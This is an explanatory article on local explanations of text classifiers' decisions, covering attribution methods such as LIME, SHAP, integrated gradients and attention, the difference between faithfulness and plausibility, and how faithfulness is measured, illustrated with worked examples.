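# Local explanations of text classifiers' decisions: their accuracy, their burden on users, and the right to have them

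## What a local explanation is and what is disputed

A text classifier assigns a text one of a fixed set of labels, usually with a probability for each label. A local explanation is an account of why the classifier gave one text its label. It usually consists of scores or highlights on the words of that text. Researchers disagree about how accurately these scores and highlights represent what the classifier did, and about how useful they are to the people who read them.

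Banks run classifiers of this kind on their customers' messages. The model computes the probability that a message is a complaint, and if the probability is high enough, the message goes to the complaints team instead of the general queue. In *Model Explainability in Deep Learning Based Natural Language Processing*, Gholizadeh and Zhou (2021) applied explanation methods to complaint data from their employer, the American bank Wells Fargo. They published only a parallel analysis of public Yelp reviews because the bank's data are confidential.

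An invented message can stand in for the confidential ones. Suppose the classifier puts the probability of a complaint at 0.94. With its explanation, the message might look like this:

> I was **charged twice** for one transfer and **nobody** has called me back.

The explanation gives each word a score, say 0.31 for "twice", 0.24 for "nobody", 0.12 for "charged", almost nothing for "for" and "and", and −0.05 for "transfer". A positive score means that the word pushed the classifier towards "complaint", and a negative score means that it pushed the other way. "Transfer" may have a negative score because it turns up in so many routine requests. The interface shows the words with the highest scores in bold.

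Highlights are most informative when the label is wrong. A Yelp reviewer who had "never had a bad meal or poor service" gave five stars, but the classifier gave the review a 0.99 probability of being a bad one. Gholizadeh and Zhou attribute such errors to negation. The unfavourable words each point to a bad review on their own, and the model had not learned how "never" changes their meaning. The same error could send a bank customer's message saying they have "never had a problem" to the complaints queue.

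### Scores, highlights and other forms

The classifier processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words; a rare word such as "chargeback" may become two or three of them. The list of scores in the example is an attribution, a set of numbers, one per token, said to measure each token's contribution to the decision. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes it as a vector

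a = (a₁, …, aₙ),

where n is the number of tokens and each aᵢ is a real number, the estimated importance of token xᵢ to the predicted label. "Estimated" is the important word. For most classifiers nobody can read these numbers off the model. A separate procedure computes them, for instance by deleting a word and recording how far the probability falls, and different procedures can give different numbers for the same text.

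A rationale is a subset of the tokens picked out as the reason for the decision, and each token is either in it or not. *Towards Human-Centred Explainability Benchmarks For Text Classification* (2022) describes two ways to get one, which are to keep the highest-scoring tokens of an attribution or to build a model that selects snippets directly. People can also mark rationales. *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (2024) gives the phrase "great movie" as the typical human rationale for calling a film review positive. Researchers often use human rationales as the standard for judging a machine's.

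Highlights are only one form of local explanation. A counterfactual explanation states what change to the input would have changed the decision. For example, without the word "nobody", the message would have gone to the general queue. A language model can also write out a reason in a sentence. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) also counts as local explanations the training examples that most influenced a prediction and the small edits to the input that make the prediction wrong.

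A global explanation, by contrast, describes how the classifier behaves over all texts or a large group of them. A common way to get one is to average the attributions from many texts and list the words with the highest averages. For the Yelp classifier, one such list began with "mediocre", "pathetic" and "lackluster". The list gives a fair idea of how the model behaves in general, but it doesn't explain why the model classified a particular review as negative when the review contains none of those words.

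### Readable by design, or explained afterwards

Some classifiers need no separate explanation procedure. Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega (2021), in *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, give linear regressions and classification trees as examples. A linear complaint classifier would keep one weight for each of the m words in its vocabulary and add up the weights of the words in the message:

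score = b + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₘcₘ,

where cⱼ is the number of times word j occurs, wⱼ is its weight and b is a constant. The contribution of "twice" is its weight times its count, and the list of contributions is the computation itself.

A neural network with hundreds of millions of weights offers nothing comparable, so people explain it with post-hoc methods, which are applied after the classifier is trained. Madsen and colleagues point out that these methods work on models already in use, cannot make the classifier less accurate, and suit legal proceedings and bank audits, which also begin once the model exists. Designing a readable model for each task is difficult, and industry rarely does it.

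The label "readable by design" is also a claim that needs checking, as Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Their example is attention, a component of many neural networks that produces a weight for each position in the text. Many researchers took those weights for a built-in explanation until several papers in 2019 cast doubt on that reading.

### The classifiers in use in 2026

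Most text classification is still done by small models that have been fine-tuned, meaning trained further on labelled examples of the task. Most of these models belong to the family of BERT, a language model that turns a text into numbers from which a final layer computes a probability for each label. In *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, Valdes Gonzalez (2026) compared three of them on four standard benchmarks with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, large language models that were given only a prompt. The small models were about as accurate or better, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost and delay. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) reports that small fine-tuned models outperformed language models 100 to 6,000 times their size on a political-science task.

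A large language model becomes a classifier when someone gives it a text and a list of labels and asks it to pick one. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) describes a version in which the software scores each label string under the prompt and picks the one with the highest score. Since September 2026, the company TypeSafe has also offered Jev, a commercial product built only for this job. Jev is a typed decision model, which *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) defines as a model that returns probabilities over options the caller supplies and generates no text.

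These newer systems have not made fine-tuned classifiers obsolete. In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) replaced the original models from 24 published papers with Jev, using a prompt and no training. Jev matched or beat the original on 12 of 46 test sets, but on only 4 of the 38 where the original had been trained on the paper's own labelled data. In a smaller group of test settings, they then fine-tuned models on 500 labelled examples. BERT-style models closed a median 59% of the gap between Jev and the original method, and an open language model with 27 billion parameters closed 97%.

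The choice of classifier affects which explanations anyone can compute. A bank that runs a fine-tuned model on its own machines has access to every weight and probability. Valdes Gonzalez notes that hosted language models typically return only the label, or a likelihood that is not comparable between providers. Jev returns probabilities, but its internals are secret and it writes no reasons. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) therefore computes word scores for such models from outside, by masking parts of the input and recording how the probabilities change. A general-purpose language model will give a written reason on request.

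### Convincing and accurate are different things

An explanation's faithfulness is how accurately it represents what the classifier did, and its plausibility is how reasonable it seems to a human reader. Jacovi and Goldberg complained in 2020 that much of the field conflated the two, and they devised a system to distinguish them.

The system displays a heat-map, which is the text with its tokens shaded by score. It shades random content words when the classifier's label is correct and random punctuation marks when the label is wrong. Suppose a clerk at the bank uses this system. She opens a message labelled "complaint", sees "branch", "Tuesday" and "transfer" shaded, finds that sensible enough and accepts the label. On the next message, two commas and a full stop are shaded, so she becomes suspicious, reads the whole message and corrects the label. She catches more errors than she would without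 the heat-map, even though every heat-map is false because the shaded tokens had nothing to do with the classifier's decision.

So an improvement in the clerk's work shows that the explanations tend to look better when the classifier is right, not that they are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg admit that their case is extreme (nobody would build this system, and one that could already identify wrong labels could correct them), but any correlation between how good an explanation looks and whether its label is correct would have some of the same effect. Sun accordingly treats utility, or whether the explanation helps its reader achieve a goal, as a third property, separate from the other two.

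Convincing but false explanations also arise without anyone intending to mislead. Suppose a complaint classifier has learned to label long messages as complaints, a possibility that Jalali, Zhou and Yu (2023) raise for real systems in *Multi-resolution Interpretation and Diagnostics Tool for Natural Language Classifiers*. A written explanation that cites the double charge would convince readers without mentioning length. The risk is greatest when the model that writes the explanations was trained on explanations written by people, because that training rewards what sounds right. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) makes this criticism of the explanations that large language models give of their own answers.

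An explanation can also be faithful to a system's reasoning but wrong about the world. Wiegreffe and Pinter, in *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, imagine a system that forecasts rain because the god of thunder is angry. If the system really does base its forecasts on that premise, this explanation is faithful and is the one its designer most needs to see, even though it is wrong about the weather.

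### Who reads explanations

That designer is one of three kinds of reader, who want different things from an explanation. The developer, who builds the classifier or checks it before use, is looking for faults. Gholizadeh and Zhou list what a bank's checkers should watch for among the influential words: phrases from standard disclaimers, the name of a chief executive, and words that reveal a customer's sex, race or age. Any of these may predict the label well in the training data and still be a bad reason for assigning it. A developer needs faithfulness above all and can do without plausibility, because an absurd explanation, if faithful, reveals a fault in the classifier.

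The decision-maker is someone who uses the classifier's output to decide, such as the clerk in the complaints team, a content moderator or a lawyer sorting documents. She has one text in front of her and wants to know whether to accept its label, so she needs to combine the model's output with what she knows herself. The doctor in Wiegreffe and Pinter's example has to know which of the patient's characteristics led to a suggested diagnosis. A plausible explanation can help the decision-maker, but when the label is wrong, it may also lead her to accept it.

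The decision subject is the person whom the decision affects. This may be the customer whose complaint sat unread in the general queue or, in a graver example from Wiegreffe and Pinter, a prisoner whose court papers a system processes before recommending for or against bail. If the recommendation depended on the word "black", the prisoner has good reason to want to know. Decision subjects see a single explanation, with no other cases to compare it with and no access to the model. They often also want to know what they could do about the outcome, and Carrillo and colleagues recommend counterfactual explanations for them.

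### Two complaints and two replies

One objection is that an explanation computed after the fact is not the classifier's reasoning. A few highlighted words are far simpler than the computation they are meant to represent, so they omit parts of it, and Jacovi and Goldberg infer that the explanation must diverge from the computation for some inputs. The reader cannot tell which inputs those are. In their worst case, a judge consults a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend and mistakes a plausible but false explanation for the real one. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whose argument they discuss, recommends using models that are readable by design instead. Jacovi and Goldberg's second 2020 paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, goes further and calls the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue.

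The other complaint is that there are too many explanations to read. Valdes Gonzalez notes that a classifier in production may process millions of texts a day. At ten seconds each, the explanations for one million messages would take about 2,800 hours to read. Jalali and colleagues, who also worked on model risk at Wells Fargo, call reviewing them all "not practical". They do not think a random sample is enough, because it is likely to miss important cases. Any one explanation also reveals little about the classifier as a whole, since a single message contains only a tiny part of the vocabulary the model relies on.

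Defenders of explanation reply that people are owed reasons. Madsen and colleagues argue that when a classifier's mistake harms someone, an explanation of the mistake is necessary to hold the responsible people or companies accountable. They connect this with the "right to explanation" that legislators have begun to adopt. On this view, the bank owes the customer an explanation of why her complaint was misdirected, even if its classifier handles millions of other messages.

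They also reply that some explanations help. Despite their doubts about quantity, Jalali and colleagues find explanations useful when a classifier has serious faults, because the highlighted words can lead a developer to them. They expect little gain when the classifier is already good. Jacovi and Goldberg also still see value in explanation, though they regard perfect faithfulness as a "unicorn". They ask for measures of how faithful a method is. Such measures might show that a method is faithful enough for classifying sentiment in film reviews but not for answering questions, or that it is faithful for only some inputs.

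## How words are given importance scores

Attributions like the one on the bank customer's message come from procedures that change the text, or the numbers representing it inside the model, and measure how the classifier's output responds. A two-word film review, "not bad", is long enough to show why different procedures can disagree about the same text. Suppose a fictional sentiment classifier returns these probabilities for the label "positive":

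| Text | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| (empty) | 0.5 |
| not | 0.4 |
| bad | 0.1 |
| not bad | 0.8 |

"Not" and "bad" each lower the probability alone, but together they raise it from 0.5 to 0.8. An attribution has to express this with one number for each word.

### Removing one word at a time

The simplest procedure deletes a word, runs the classifier again and records how far the probability falls:

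score of word i = f(whole text) − f(text without word i)

Removing "not" from the review "not bad" lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.1, so "not" scores 0.7. Removing "bad" lowers it to 0.4, so "bad" scores 0.4. Scoring every word in a text of n words takes n + 1 runs of the classifier, and the user needs only the probabilities it returns.

The user must decide what, if anything, replaces a deleted word. The software can close the gap or insert a placeholder, such as the "unknown word" token in many models' vocabularies. Either option may produce text unlike anything in the training data, and the two can give different scores.

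The scores for "not bad" add up to 1.1, although the two words together raised the probability by only 0.3. The excess is easier to see with the four probabilities written as one formula, in which z₁ is 1 if "not" is present and 0 if it is absent, and z₂ does the same for "bad":

f = 0.5 − 0.1z₁ − 0.4z₂ + 0.8z₁z₂

The last term is the interaction between the words, the part of the output that appears only when both are present. Deleting either word removes the whole 0.8, so the procedure counts it twice, once in 0.7 (−0.1 + 0.8) and once in 0.4 (−0.4 + 0.8). An attribution scores only single words, so every method must either include the 0.8 in those scores or leave it out.

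### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed deleting words in many combinations. Their method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), makes thousands of copies of the text, each with a random selection of words missing, and runs the classifier on all of them. It then fits a linear model to the resulting probabilities:

g = β₀ + β₁z₁ + … + βₙzₙ

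Here zⱼ is 1 if a copy still contains word j, and the coefficient βⱼ is that word's score.

Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe how the standard software does this. For each copy it picks at random how many distinct words to delete, from one to all of them, and then which ones. All occurrences of a word go together, so a review that contains "good" ten times gets a single score for all ten. The fit minimises

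Σ πᵢ (f(xᵢ) − g(zᵢ))²

over the copies, plus a small penalty on large coefficients. The weight πᵢ is close to 1 for a copy that has lost few words and close to 0 for one that has lost nearly all. A parameter called the bandwidth controls how quickly the weight falls, and thereby which copies count as the text's neighbourhood.

If the four versions of "not bad" have equal weight, the least-squares fit is g = 0.3 + 0.3z₁ + 0z₂, so "not" scores 0.3 and "bad" scores 0. This model predicts 0.3 for the empty text and for "bad", and 0.6 for "not" and for "not bad". Each prediction is off by 0.2 because the model adds separate word scores and has no term for the interaction between the words. "Bad" scores 0 because it lowers the probability by 0.4 on its own and raises it by 0.4 after "not", and the two effects cancel.

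LIME's default weights produce different scores. Mardaoui and Garreau's formula gives the whole text a weight of 1, a copy with half its words about 0.50, and the empty text about 0.0003. Fitting the same four texts with these weights gives scores of 0.70 for "not" and 0.40 for "bad", much the same as the scores from removing one word at a time. Almost all of the error now comes from the empty text, for which the fitted model predicts an impossible probability of −0.30.

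The choice of neighbourhood alone moves the score of "bad" from 0 to 0.4, and it can also reverse a score's sign. In one experiment by Mardaoui and Garreau, the word "came" counted against the label at a small bandwidth and in favour of it at a larger one. They know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth, and they find the default unsatisfactory in many respects.

The user also sets the number of copies (5,000 by default) and the number of words to display. In 2016, a laptop could process 5,000 copies in under three seconds for a classifier made of 1,000 decision trees. Mardaoui and Garreau prove that the scores approach fixed values as the number of copies grows, but the number of copies their proof requires rises with the ninth power of the number of distinct words. They also prove that LIME's scores are approximately correct for a linear classifier, where each word's score should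 be its weight times its rescaled frequency in the text.

Neural networks come with no such assurance. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that if a classifier is highly non-linear even close to the text, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the sampled copies and reporting the result to the user. For "not bad", this would reveal the errors of 0.2.

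Even rough scores can reveal a serious flaw in a classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it labelled 94% of held-out posts correctly. LIME's top words for one post included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

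### Shapley values and SHAP

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised a rule for dividing the payoff of a cooperative game among its players. When the rule is applied to a text, the players are the words. The words are added one at a time, in every possible order, and a word's score is the average change in the classifier's probability when that word is added.

The words in "not bad" can be added to an empty text in two orders. If "not" comes first, it changes the probability by −0.1, and "bad" then adds 0.4. If "bad" comes first, it changes the probability by −0.4, and "not" then adds 0.7. Averaged over both orders, "not" scores 0.3 and "bad" scores 0. These scores add up to 0.3, the difference in probability between the whole text and the empty one, because each word receives half of the interaction between them.

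For n words, the score of word i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of words that does not include word i. Here v(S) is the classifier's output when only the words in S are present, and |S| is the number of words in S. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the words in S come before word i.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave the main argument for using this rule. They considered all explanations that, like LIME's, are a sum of scores for the features present, and imposed three conditions:

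- The scores, together with a base value, add up to the classifier's output.
- A feature that is absent scores zero.
- If the classifier changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its score does not fall.

Only Shapley values satisfy all three. Lundberg and Lee named their version SHAP, for Shapley additive explanations.

An exact calculation needs the output for all 2ⁿ combinations of words, which is four for "not bad" but over a million for a text of 20 words. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a taxonomy of these methods, consider it generally infeasible beyond 20 features. Lundberg and Lee therefore proposed an approximation, Kernel SHAP, which is LIME's regression with no penalty and with this weight for a copy that keeps k of the n words:

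π = (n − 1) / [ C(n, k) × k × (n − k) ]

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from n. The weight is infinite for the empty text and the whole text, so the fit has to match both exactly. For "not bad", it gives 0.3 and 0, the same scores as the equal-weight fit, but the two fits are guaranteed to agree only when the text has two words. All the error now falls on the two one-word texts, each missed by 0.4. Fitting all 2ⁿ combinations gives the Shapley values, but in practice the user samples as many combinations as the budget allows.

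The proof does not determine v(S), and Sarpong and Commey say that choosing it is often the most consequential step in the calculation. The user can replace each missing word with a fixed placeholder or average the output over many substitutes. The substitutes can be drawn without regard to the remaining words, which could turn "not bad" into "Tuesday bad", or restricted to words that fit, as in "so bad" and "too bad". The two averages are equal only if the features are independent of each other, which the words of a sentence are not.

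### Gradient times input and integrated gradients

A neural network turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers from which it computes everything else. Because the output varies with these numbers, calculus can take the place of deletion. The gradient ∇f for a token's embedding e measures how fast the output would change if each number in e changed slightly. Gradient times input multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products:

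score of the token = e · ∇f

One forward and one backward pass through the network score all tokens at once, but the user needs access to the model's weights. Another option is to score a token by the size of its gradient alone. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, note that such scores are never negative, so they cannot distinguish words that support the label from words that oppose it.

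The gradient depends on what the network computes when words are only partly present, so the four probabilities for "not bad" do not determine it. The simplest assumption is that the formula f = 0.5 − 0.1z₁ − 0.4z₂ + 0.8z₁z₂ also holds for values of z₁ and z₂ between 0 and 1. With both words fully present, the slope is then 0.7 for "not" and 0.4 for "bad", and gradient times input gives the same scores as removing one word at a time. For a real network, the two methods would usually give different scores, since the output need not change at a constant rate as a word is gradually removed.

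A changing slope can also give an important word a score near zero. Sarpong and Commey use f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) as an example. As x goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 0.993, but at x = 1 the curve is nearly flat and the gradient is only 0.034. Classifiers that return probabilities have the same problem, because their output curve flattens near 1, where they are most confident.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solved this by averaging the gradient over a path. Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input x′ that stands for the absence of information and moves in a straight line to the actual input x:

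score of xᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

A token's score is the sum of the scores for the numbers in its embedding. For "not bad", the inputs for both words rise together from 0 to 1, so z₁ = z₂ = α. The slope for "not" is −0.1 + 0.8α, which averages 0.3 over the path. The slope for "bad" is −0.4 + 0.8α, which averages 0.

These happen to be the Shapley values, but integrated gradients and Shapley values can differ. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients assign the whole output to x₁, which sets the minimum, while Shapley values assign half to each variable. The researchers call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

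Software replaces the integral with a sum over steps, each of which requires a forward and a backward run. The scores should add up to F(x) − F(x′), so the user can check whether the steps were small enough. If the software takes the gradient at the end of each of ten steps, "not" scores 0.34 and "bad" 0.04, a total of 0.38 instead of 0.30. With a hundred steps, the total is 0.308. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend between 20 and 300 steps. According to *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019), this keeps the error within 5%. In *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021), 128 steps were enough for an image classifier.

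The baseline is harder to choose. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest all-zero embeddings and advise checking that the model's output for them is near zero. The fictional classifier returns 0.5 for the empty text, so its scores explain only how far its output is from 0.5. A user could also choose "bad" as the baseline. Only "not" changes along that path, so "not" gets 0.7 and "bad" gets 0.

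The path can also be curved instead of straight. According to *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025), curved paths preserve the total and most of the method's other formal properties, but they may lose symmetry, the guarantee that two inputs with the same role and the same values receive equal scores.

### Attention weights read as importance

Attention weights are different in that the classifier computes them anyway. In BERT-style models, the final layer works from a marker token at the start of the text. Each attention head, one of many parallel units, computes a query vector q for the marker, plus a key vector kₜ and a value vector vₜ for each token t. The attention on token t is

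αₜ = exp(q · kₜ / √d) / Σᵤ exp(q · kᵤ / √d)

where d is the length of the vectors and the sum runs over all tokens u. The head then passes on the average of the value vectors, weighted by αₜ. Reading attention as importance means taking these weights as the scores. It costs one forward run.

The user still has to combine the heads, and Lopardo and colleagues show that averaging over them can give a very different explanation from taking the maximum. If there are several layers, attention rollout averages each layer's attention matrix with the identity matrix, to account for what the layer passes on unchanged, and then multiplies the resulting matrices together.

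For "not bad", the weights might be 0.35 and 0.65. The four probabilities do not constrain them, and both are positive even though each word alone lowers the probability. The weights would also be the same when explaining why "negative" got a probability of 0.2, whereas scores from removal, LIME, SHAP or integrated gradients would all change sign.

Lopardo and colleagues worked out what attention omits by deriving formulas for several methods on the same one-layer sentiment classifier. With a single head, LIME's score for a word that occurs once is approximately

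(3/2) × W(αₜvₜ − αₕvₕ)

where W contains the final layer's weights, and αₕ and vₕ belong to the placeholder that replaces the word. Attention is only one factor in this expression. If Wvₜ is zero, the word's attention has no influence on the score, however large it is. The formula also shows how much depends on the placeholder, since a word whose αₜvₜ resembles the placeholder's gets a score near zero.

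Both ways of combining the attention heads ranked "popular" as the most important word in one review, and no other method did. Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradients and LIME are more informative than attention, but they caution that their formulas may not apply to deeper networks. Researchers still dispute whether attention weights explain anything.

### How the methods relate

Sarpong and Commey trace the differences between additive attributions to five choices: what counts as a feature being absent, which reference input to compare the actual input with, which path to follow between them, how to sample altered inputs, and which rule to use to pass a quantity back through the network. The last choice applies to methods such as layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output among the units of each layer in turn until it reaches the tokens.

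Several methods are special cases of others. Removing one word gives the term of the Shapley average in which that word is added last. Gradient times input is integrated gradients with one step and a baseline of zeros. Sarpong and Commey think a disagreement between two methods reveals something about the classifier only to the extent that the methods make the same choices. The scores of 0.4 and 0 for "bad" are both correct, because one compares the review with a version lacking that word and the other averages the word's effect over the orders in which the words could be added.

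Neither score shows the interaction, and Sarpong and Commey consider this the main difficulty with token scores for language, because the meaning of a sentence depends on how its words combine. Some methods also score pairs of words. The Shapley–Taylor index gives −0.1 to "not", −0.4 to "bad" and 0.8 to the pair. A reader can calculate the other three probabilities from these scores and the 0.5 for the empty text. But a text of 30 words has 435 pairs, and interactions can involve three or more words.

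### What is practicable on current models

| Method | Access needed | Runs for a text of 30 distinct words |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one word at a time | Outputs | 31 |
| LIME, default settings | Outputs | 5,000 |
| Exact Shapley values | Outputs | About 1.07 billion |
| Kernel SHAP | Outputs | As many as the user samples |
| Gradient times input | Weights | 1, forward and backward |
| Integrated gradients | Weights | 20 to 300, forward and backward |
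| Attention weights | Internal values | 1, forward |

A bank that runs a fine-tuned BERT-style classifier on its own machines can use any of these methods except exact Shapley values. An openly available large language model gives the same access, but each run takes more computation. Removing one word at a time and gradient times input remain the practical options, while LIME's 5,000 runs are hard to justify for routine use.

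Gradient and attention methods can't be used on hosted models, but removal, LIME and Kernel SHAP can if the model returns probabilities, as Jev does. If each call took one second, removal would take about half a minute for the 30-word text, and LIME about 83 minutes. Running the calls in parallel would shorten the wait but not reduce the bill. If a model returns only a label, the user can see only whether a deletion changes that label. With a threshold of 0.5, deleting either word of "not bad" changes the label to "negative", so the two words look equally important.

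Sarpong and Commey call attribution for large language models "largely an open problem", and the computation required is only part of the reason. The same input can produce different outputs when the model samples its answer, and it is unclear whether to score pieces of words, phrases or whole documents. A language model used as a classifier also receives instructions and a list of labels. In a prompt that asks whether "not bad" is positive or negative, the question has more words than the review, and the user has to decide whether to score the question's words too.

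## How faithfulness is measured

Researchers have to test attributions indirectly, because they don't know the classifier's actual reasoning and wouldn't need attributions if they did. They change the text, run the classifier again and see whether its output changes as the attribution implies. If an attribution has identified the words behind a decision, changing those words should have a large effect on the output. There are many ways to measure this effect, and they can rank the same attributions in opposite orders.

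### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *ERASER*, defined the two measures that became the most widely used. ERASER is a benchmark of seven datasets in which people marked the passages that support each label. Let f(x) be the probability of the label that the classifier gives to the whole text x, and let r be the rationale. Then

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

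sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

Both formulas track the probability of the original label, even if the classifier would give the shortened text a different label. High comprehensiveness is good because it means that the classifier loses confidence when the rationale is removed. Low sufficiency is good, despite the name, because it measures how much confidence the classifier loses when it is given only the rationale. Either number can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means that the classifier became more confident after the rationale was removed.

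Suppose a bank customer's message consists of the words "not only terrible", and an invented complaint classifier returns these probabilities:

| Text | Probability of "complaint" |
|---|---|
| not only terrible | 0.95 |
| terrible | 0.90 |
| only | 0.50 |
| not only | 0.55 |
| not terrible | 0.30 |

One explanation highlights "terrible" and another highlights "only".

| Rationale | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
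|---|---|---|
| terrible | 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05 | 0.95 − 0.55 = 0.40 |
| only | 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45 | 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65 |

The two measures rank the words differently, though both are correct about the classifier. "Terrible" is the better rationale by sufficiency, because the word is nearly enough for the label on its own. "Only" is better by comprehensiveness, because although it has no effect alone, removing it leaves "not terrible", which is barely a complaint. If the bank's threshold is 0.5, deleting "only" sends the message to the general queue and deleting "terrible" does not.

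An attribution must be converted into a rationale before these formulas can be applied. DeYoung and colleagues take the k highest-scoring tokens, where k is the average length of the human rationales in the dataset. Because the result depends on k, they also offer a version that averages the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. Both versions use only the order of the scores, so an attribution that gives three words 0.31, 0.24 and 0.12 gets the same result as one that gives them 0.90, 0.02 and 0.01.

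Both measures are also hard to interpret without a baseline. DeYoung and colleagues computed them for random scores, and the average sufficiency was 0.330 for a classifier of film reviews but −0.026 for a much weaker classifier of articles about clinical trials. A sufficiency of 0.1 would therefore be far better than chance for the film-review classifier but worse than chance for the clinical-trial classifier. DeYoung and colleagues presented their measures as a starting point and called the best way to measure faithfulness "an open question".

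### Infidelity

A measure can also test the sizes of the scores. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, treat an attribution as a set of predictions about how far the output will fall when the input changes:

infidelity = E[ (I · φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))² ]

Infidelity is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual fall in the classifier's output when the input is perturbed, so lower is better. If φ is the attribution and I is a random perturbation subtracted from the input x, the predicted fall is I · φ and the actual fall is f(x) − f(x − I). When the perturbations delete whole words, the predicted fall is the sum of the deleted words' scores.

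Measured faithfulness depends heavily on the choice of perturbation. The review "not bad" from the previous section illustrates this: deleting both words lowers the probability of "positive" by 0.3.

| Scores for "not" and "bad" | Infidelity, deleting one word at random | Infidelity, deleting both words |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.4 (removing one word at a time) | 0 | 0.64 |
| 0.3 and 0 (Shapley values) | 0.16 | 0 |

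Yeh and colleagues prove that this happens generally. If the perturbations delete single features, the scores obtained by removing one feature at a time have the lowest infidelity. If they make tiny changes to single features, the gradient does. If they delete combinations of features with the weights that Kernel SHAP uses, Shapley values do. The choice of perturbations therefore largely determines which method scores best. Yeh and colleagues regard this as a strength, because a designer can decide which changes matter and derive the best explanation for them. It is less desirable when infidelity is used to compare existing methods.

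"On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations" pairs infidelity with sensitivity, which is the most an explanation's scores can change when the input changes slightly. An explanation that is the same for every input has a perfect sensitivity of zero but no value, so sensitivity alone cannot measure quality.

### Why measures give opposite rankings

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that the problem with "not only terrible" can arise even without a word like "not", which reverses the meaning of its neighbour. In their example, adding a feature never lowers the classifier's score.

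The example has four features, A, B, C and D, and a score of 20 when all are present. Deleting A lowers the score by 12, deleting B by 3, C by 2 and D by 1. The score is 1 with only A and B present, 7 with B and C, 6 with C and D, and 5 with A and D. The example compares three attributions for the score of 20. Infidelity uses single deletions, and the other two measures use each attribution's top two features as the rationale.

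| Scores for A, B, C, D | Top two | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | A, B | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | B, C | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | C, D | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution does best on one measure. The top row exactly predicts the effect of each single deletion, but A and B are a very poor rationale by sufficiency because they produce a score of only 1 on their own. C and D look minor when deleted one at a time, but deleting both leaves only A and B, so the score falls to 1. Dividing everything by 20 turns the scores into probabilities without changing any ranking. The proof establishes that any two of these measures can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders, but not how often they do so for real classifiers and texts.

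Shanklin and colleagues describe measures of this kind by three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which model responses count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results into one number. They rewrite eight published measures in these terms, including the six below.

| Measure | Altered inputs | What counts in the explanation's favour | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
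| Infidelity | Random perturbations | The scores predict the change in output | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features, all of one size, replaced | Larger total scores go with larger falls | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | The text without the rationale | A large fall | One comparison |
| Area over the perturbation curve | Inputs with more and more of the top-ranked features replaced | Large falls, early | Mean |
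| Sufficiency | The rationale alone | A high remaining probability | One comparison |
| Prediction gap on unimportant features | Inputs with low-ranked features changed | Little change in either direction | Mean |

Some measures in the table differ less than their names suggest. Comprehensiveness and the area over the perturbation curve, for example, apply the same test to different inputs. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, however, are based on different interpretations of what an explanation means.

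Shanklin and colleagues argue that a highlighted word cannot be judged accurate or inaccurate until someone specifies what the highlight means. Highlighting "only" might mean that the label depended on "only", which is true of the invented classifier, or that "only" was enough to produce the label, which is false. Whether the highlight is faithful depends on which meaning is intended. They conclude that faithfulness is one requirement that people have not fully specified. In their view, each measure defines a different quantity, so building better versions of the measures would not make their results converge.

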